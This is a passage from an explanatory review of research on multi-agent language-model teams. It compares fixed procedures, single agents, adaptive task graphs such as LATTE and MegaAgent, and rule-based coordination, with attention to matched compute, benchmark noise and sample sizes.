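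Two procedures can also have the same success rate but fail differently. On a set of varied command-line tasks, the fixed points and the learned rule both solved 34.7%, but each solved 12 runs that the other failed. Verification was the main failure in 82% of failed runs with the fixed points and 53% with the learned rule.

A natural next step is for the software to block delivery until the cheaper model has addressed the advisor's objection. Sowietzki and colleagues didn't test this, and it could backfire if the advice is wrong or too vague to act on. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, writers who had to revise their reports mostly added hedges.

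## Fixed procedures compared with single agents and flexible teams

A procedure can remove many of a team's failures and still not be worth using if one agent would do the job as well for less money, or if a team without a fixed plan would do it better. It helps to know whether a comparison gave each system the same compute (the amount of work the models do, usually counted in tokens or model calls), because a team that reads and writes five times as much as another should do somewhat better whatever its procedure.

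### One agent with the same tools

In the *E2EDev* tests of web projects, a model working alone met more requirements than ChatDev or MetaGPT, presumably with far fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues (2026) gave their single agents the same tools and retrieved documents as the teams. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu and colleagues found that the single agents often matched or beat the teams at much lower cost. The difference in compute doesn't weaken this result, because the single agents had less of it.

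Equal access to information matters as much as equal compute. Suppose the removals company finds that its team writes better quotes than a single agent, but only the team can look up the distance between two addresses. The improvement may come entirely from the distance lookup. Ao and colleagues (2026), whom Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also cite, proved more generally that if two designs differ in their tools, retrieved documents or transcript length, a difference in scores can't be attributed to how the agents coordinate.

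Nechepurenko and Shuvalov knew of no published study of agent teams that met this standard, although Yang and colleagues' test of roles comes close. They tried to meet it by holding the model, tools and prompt template constant while comparing five ways of coordinating agents. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, without web search, to forecast 100 yes-or-no events from a betting site that were settled after the model's training data ended. No difference between any two designs remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It isn't clear whether the designs had equal compute, because the abstract treats total compute as a result of each design, while the introduction lists the token budget per question among the things held constant.

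The best-known short pipeline is Agentless, which Xia and colleagues built in 2024 to repair software. A program asks a model to find the faulty code and write several possible repairs, then runs tests to help choose one. It uses no team, and no agent chooses the next step. Agentless did well against the more elaborate repair agents of its time at a low cost.

This result is evidence against teams but not against fixed procedures, because Agentless follows a fixed procedure. Its steps always run in the same order and include a check, with no separate roles and no handoffs between agents with different views of the work. CodeT also follows a fixed procedure without roles or handoffs, and it did about as well as FlowGen's Scrum team by having one model write both programs and tests.

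### How large a gain has to be

Differences between agent systems can also come from luck. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured how much in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, which tested whether agents do better if they can learn from one another's failed attempts. The agents served simulated customers of an online shop in τ²-bench, a benchmark that checks whether the shop's database ends up in the right state. Each system tried 100 tasks twice with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and stored its failures from the first attempt for use in the second.

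The store is empty on the first attempt, so it can't help. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared a system that had no access to the store with one whose software searched it during each tool call. They checked that both would send the model equivalent requests while the store was empty. The system without the store still came out 10 points ahead, but the gap was zero when they reran everything.

A third system added a summary of earlier failures to the agent's instructions. On the first attempt, before there were any failures to summarise, it beat the system with the searching software by 18 points (p = 0.012 after correction). In the second run it was 3 points behind. If Kaliyev and Maryanskyy had run the test only once, they could easily have reported the 18-point lead as a real effect.

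Gaps of about 10 points between equally good systems aren't surprising with 100 tasks. If two such systems try the same n tasks and get different results on a share d of them, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(d/n). In the first run the two equivalent systems differed on 32 tasks, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points. About 95% of the gaps between equally good systems would then be within 11 points of zero.

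The same reasoning gives the number of tasks needed to detect a real gain of size Δ. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 threshold, when both systems try the same tasks, the standard formula is roughly:

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ²

The table gives the sample sizes that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculated, for a baseline that solves half the tasks.

| Real gain | Tasks needed, same tasks for both systems | Tasks needed per system, different tasks |
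|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,003 | 1,565 |
| 10 points | 249 | 388 |
| 15 points | 110 | 170 |
| 20 points | 61 | 93 |

By this standard, many published tests used too few tasks for the size of the gains they report. Even if ChatDev's review loop fixed five programs and broke none, the formula would require about 48 tasks, but Cemri and colleagues used 32.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the range of chance gaps a noise floor and compare ten published gains with it. Seven were below 12 points, including MetaGPT's gain on SoftwareDev (under 10 points) and AgentVerse's gain on HumanEval (1.8 points). They give this as a reason to measure the noise and don't claim that any of the gains are false. The word "floor" is slightly misleading, because the range shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With 1,000 tasks it would be about 3.5 points either way, so a gain of 6 points could be reliable in a study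 that large but due to chance in a smaller one.

The range also depends on the model and the task. The gaps on the first attempt were about zero in a test with 30 airline tasks, but ranged from 3 to 20 points on 30 shop tasks with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Computing resources can also affect scores. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy cite Anthropic's engineering report *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) for gaps of 6 points on coding tasks between runs with different processor and memory allowances.

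The store of failures made no detectable difference. In the first run, all three systems solved 54% of the tasks on the second attempt. On the tasks they had failed before, the two systems that could use the store did slightly worse than the one that couldn't, but these comparisons involve very few tasks.

### Teams that change their plan during the work

MetaGPT decides which files to write, and in what order, before it writes any code. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) tested it against a team they call LATTE, which can revise its plan, in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*.

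LATTE keeps its plan as a task graph, a chart of subtasks with arrows showing which must be finished before others can start. A lead agent draws the first version, and four workers carry out the subtasks. Idle workers can claim any subtask that is ready. A worker that finds more work, such as a second bug hidden by the first, can add a subtask. The lead can take a stalled subtask away from a worker, close one whose work is finished, or order a check.

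LATTE also has a procedure. Its developers fixed which changes to the plan each agent may make, and a subtask can't start until everything it depends on is finished, much as MetaGPT's architect can't start without a requirements document. The agents decide the plan itself and how to divide the work.

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared LATTE with four other teams of five agents. These were the original 2023 release of MetaGPT, a team whose lead directed four workers by message, a team of equals with no leader, and a version of LATTE that couldn't change its plan after the work began. Each team tried each of three tasks ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten times with GPT-5.2, for 300 runs in all.

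In the data analysis task, the teams had to find three planted patterns in 400 employee records with cryptic column names. In the debugging task, they had to fix eight bugs in a signal-processing library. In the third task, they had to add six modules to a text-processing library. All teams had at most 40 rounds, but their token use wasn't matched.

| Team | Data analysis | Debugging | Library extension | All tasks | Tokens per run | Minutes per run |
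|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 96% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| No leader | 93% | 100% | 27% | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Lead and workers | 94% | 90% | 23% | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| LATTE with a frozen plan | 88% | 44% | 40% | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| MetaGPT | 75% | 32% | 6% | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

MetaGPT had by far the lowest accuracy, used 2.7 times as many tokens as LATTE and took more than three times as long. These token and time figures cover only what Mieczkowski and colleagues call successful trials. When they allowed for runs that never finished, MetaGPT's token use was nearly five times LATTE's.

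Some of the difference in accuracy may come from where MetaGPT puts its files. Mieczkowski and colleagues say that it saves its output wherever the architect's design specifies, which may not be where the task requires it. A correct module in the wrong folder would probably fail the tests. This is a fault in the procedure, but a developer could fix it without making the plan flexible. A similarly narrow fault may have lowered MetaGPT's results in *E2EDev*.

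The teams also had different information. LATTE's agents could run the project's test suite at any time, and the leaderless team and the team with a lead received the latest test results in every round. MetaGPT relied on its own test engineer's tests. It also builds new programs from a short request, so finding bugs in an existing library is an unusual job for it. Ao and colleagues' objection applies here, because we can't tell from the gap in scores how much harm the fixed order did.

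The version of LATTE with a frozen plan is a much better comparison because it has the same lead, workers and basic software. The two versions scored the same on the library extension, where the team knows from the start which functions it must write. They were close on data analysis but far apart on debugging, where the team with the frozen plan fixed everything in only 44% of runs. A plan made in advance will probably leave out a bug that the team can't see until it has fixed another.

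But besides freezing the plan, the researchers turned off the lead's power to reassign stalled work and order checks, as well as a feature that adds a repair task when tests fail. Many fixed procedures allow this kind of recovery. For example, MetaGPT's engineer can retry after a failed test, and ChatDev has several rounds of review. The printed prompt for the frozen team's workers also tells them to add a repair task if the tests are still failing, although the software had disabled that action. The result is strong evidence that a team needs some way to return to unfinished work, but weaker evidence that it needs to make its own plan.

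The leaderless team was 6 points less accurate than LATTE, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.16), but it used nearly three times as many tokens. Its agents overwrote one another's work 35 times per run, compared with 4 times for LATTE, and produced about 78,000 characters per run that never appeared in the final product, compared with about 5,000. LATTE's rules about who works on what seem to have saved tokens without making the answers much more accurate.

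LATTE's lead ordered a check in only 19% of runs. These runs were harder and took 18 rounds on average, compared with 8 for successful runs without a check. Mieczkowski and colleagues interpret this as good judgement about when to verify. It could also mean that the lead orders checks once a run is already going badly. The researchers didn't test a version that always checks.

The results come from only three tasks, which Mieczkowski and colleagues designed to bring out differences in coordination. Repeating a task 20 times reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't show whether the results would hold on other tasks. They also didn't compare the teams with a single agent, and they acknowledge that one agent might be enough for short or simple jobs.

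### A team that writes its own procedure

In *MegaAgent*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) go further and let a model design the team from only a short user prompt. A boss agent splits the job into parts and creates an agent to manage each one. Those agents can recruit helpers, which can recruit more.

The MegaAgent paper compares agent teams by asking them to write a game of Gobang, in which two players try to get five pieces in a row, with a computer opponent. The teams ran on GPT-4o, or on GPT-4 if they didn't work with GPT-4o. MegaAgent created seven agents and produced a complete game in 800 seconds. MetaGPT finished in 480 seconds, but its computer opponent never made a move and the game didn't end correctly.

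Wang and colleagues list three faults in MetaGPT's attempts. Some of the code wouldn't run, which they attribute to a lack of debugging tools. Some programs were the wrong game, such as tic-tac-toe, and some went into endless loops because parts were unfinished. They link only the wrong games to the procedure, naming a "simplistic SOP" and too little communication as the likely causes. A lack of debugging tools would be a problem for any team, with or without a procedure.

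This is weak evidence against fixed procedures because it concerns a single program and the teams seem to have had only a few attempts each. The comparison also wasn't matched for compute. MegaAgent used about 1.2 million tokens on its game, and the comparison lists the teams' running times but not their token use. An extra testing round for MetaGPT might have fixed the opponent with a fraction of those tokens.

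MegaAgent also depends on a procedure that its developers wrote. Every agent keeps a checklist, the agent managing each group reviews the group's work, and the boss agent reviews the final output. When Wang and colleagues removed this monitoring, the team finished in 300 seconds instead of 800, but the game no longer ended correctly. When they removed the hierarchy, the computer opponent also stopped working. These results support fixed checks at least as much as free planning.

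Wang and colleagues most likely copied MetaGPT's scores on short programming problems from Hong and colleagues instead of rerunning the system, and swapped them by mistake. They give MetaGPT 82.3% on HumanEval and 81.7% on MBPP, against 93.3% and 92.2% for MegaAgent, and state that every system used GPT-4o. Hong and colleagues reported 81.7% on HumanEval and 82.3% on MBPP for MetaGPT without its code-running loop. Against MetaGPT with its loop, MegaAgent's lead would shrink from about 11 points on both benchmarks to 7 on HumanEval and 5 on MBPP, and some of the remaining lead may come from the newer model.

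In another test, the teams had to write policies for an imaginary country. MegaAgent recruited 590 agents and wrote a full set of policies, while MetaGPT produced a Python program. A fixed procedure modeled on a software company turns any request into a software project, so a user with varied jobs would need a different procedure for each kind of job or a way of choosing among them.

### Explicit rules and a free-form coordinator

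The best evidence for structure comes from a test in *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) of what a team should do when its members disagree. Three agents running on the same model answer a question separately. The team then either discusses the question or stops, and the majority answer wins. The questions cover common sense, likely explanations for events, the acceptability of people's behaviour, and a mixture of all three.

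Kwak compared several ways of running the discussion. In the simplest, the agents discuss the question without a leader. In another, a coordinator running on the same model reads the answers, writes free-form guidance to each agent and decides when to stop. The others follow explicit rules based on theories of leadership. The most successful of these, called situational, reopens the question if the agents disagree, or if they agree but their reasons seem to conflict, and closes it once two of the three agree.

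All the methods started from the same recorded first answers, so none could benefit from a lucky start, and all had the same limit on rounds. Kwak didn't equalize token use, but the situational rules used fewer tokens than open discussion with all three models, so extra compute can't explain any advantage over open discussion. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost compared with a simple vote on the first answers.

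| Model and questions | Free-form coordinator | Situational rules | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, all four sets | −0.7 to +0.3 | −1.8 to +2.7 | −0.7 to +1.1 |
| gemma-4-31B, all four sets | −8.3 to −5.7 | −1.3 to +2.3 | −0.3 to +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, behaviour questions | +2.7 | +8.7 | +0.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, the other three sets | −1.0 to +3.1 | +0.3 to +2.7 | +0.4 to +0.7 |

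With gemma, the free-form coordinator clearly lowered accuracy on all four sets of questions, mostly by changing the team's correct answers to wrong ones. On the behaviour questions, it overturned 24% of the correct majorities and corrected under 2% of the wrong ones, while the situational rules stayed close to the vote. With Llama, the rules beat the coordinator by 6 points on the behaviour questions (p = 0.016). Overall, the rules were clearly better than the coordinator in five of the twelve combinations of model and questions, and never clearly worse.

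Kwak also tried a controller that chose at random among three of the same actions: accepting an answer, revising it or exploring another line of reasoning. It repaired 0.9% of wrong majorities, compared with 13.3% for the situational rules and 6.1% for open discussion. In another test, the team reopened questions at random moments, but about as often as under the situational rules. It scored 47.7% on Llama's behaviour questions, compared with 51.7% under the rules. The benefit seems to come largely from reopening a question at the right moment.

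The gain can be calculated in the same way as for a checker, since reopening a question can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. On Llama's behaviour questions, the first majority was wrong in 172 of 300 runs. The situational rules corrected 49 of these and spoiled 23 of the 128 correct majorities, for a net gain of 26 answers, or 8.7 percentage points. In one of the spoiled cases, all three agents had correctly answered that it was unacceptable to feed pets leftovers against a vet's advice. The rules reopened the question because the agents' reasons seemed to conflict, and all three changed their answers.

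That is the only combination in which the rules made the team significantly more accurate than open discussion. Kwak argues that rules help only if the first majority is often wrong, the agents can find the right answer, and open discussion doesn't already find it. This account predicts the many cases without a gain quite well, but the evidence for a gain comes from that one combination. On hard maths problems, open discussion outperformed the situational rules by 5.6 points with Llama and 8.8 points with gemma.

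The comparison with the coordinator on Llama has another weakness. Kwak's servers no longer offered that model when the coordinator test began, so an outside provider ran the coordinator's rounds. Some of the 6 points may come from that change. The gemma results don't have this problem because everything ran on the same servers.

For developers, Kwak's results are most relevant to an agent's power to send work back. They come close to testing Agachan and colleagues' proposal that failed checks should trigger revisions, because they compare a coordinator that relied on its own judgement with one that followed a rule. On these short questions, the coordinator using its own judgement did more harm. The rule is easy to program because it mostly depends on whether three answers match, but a software team rarely has three answers to compare and would need another signal, such as a failed test.
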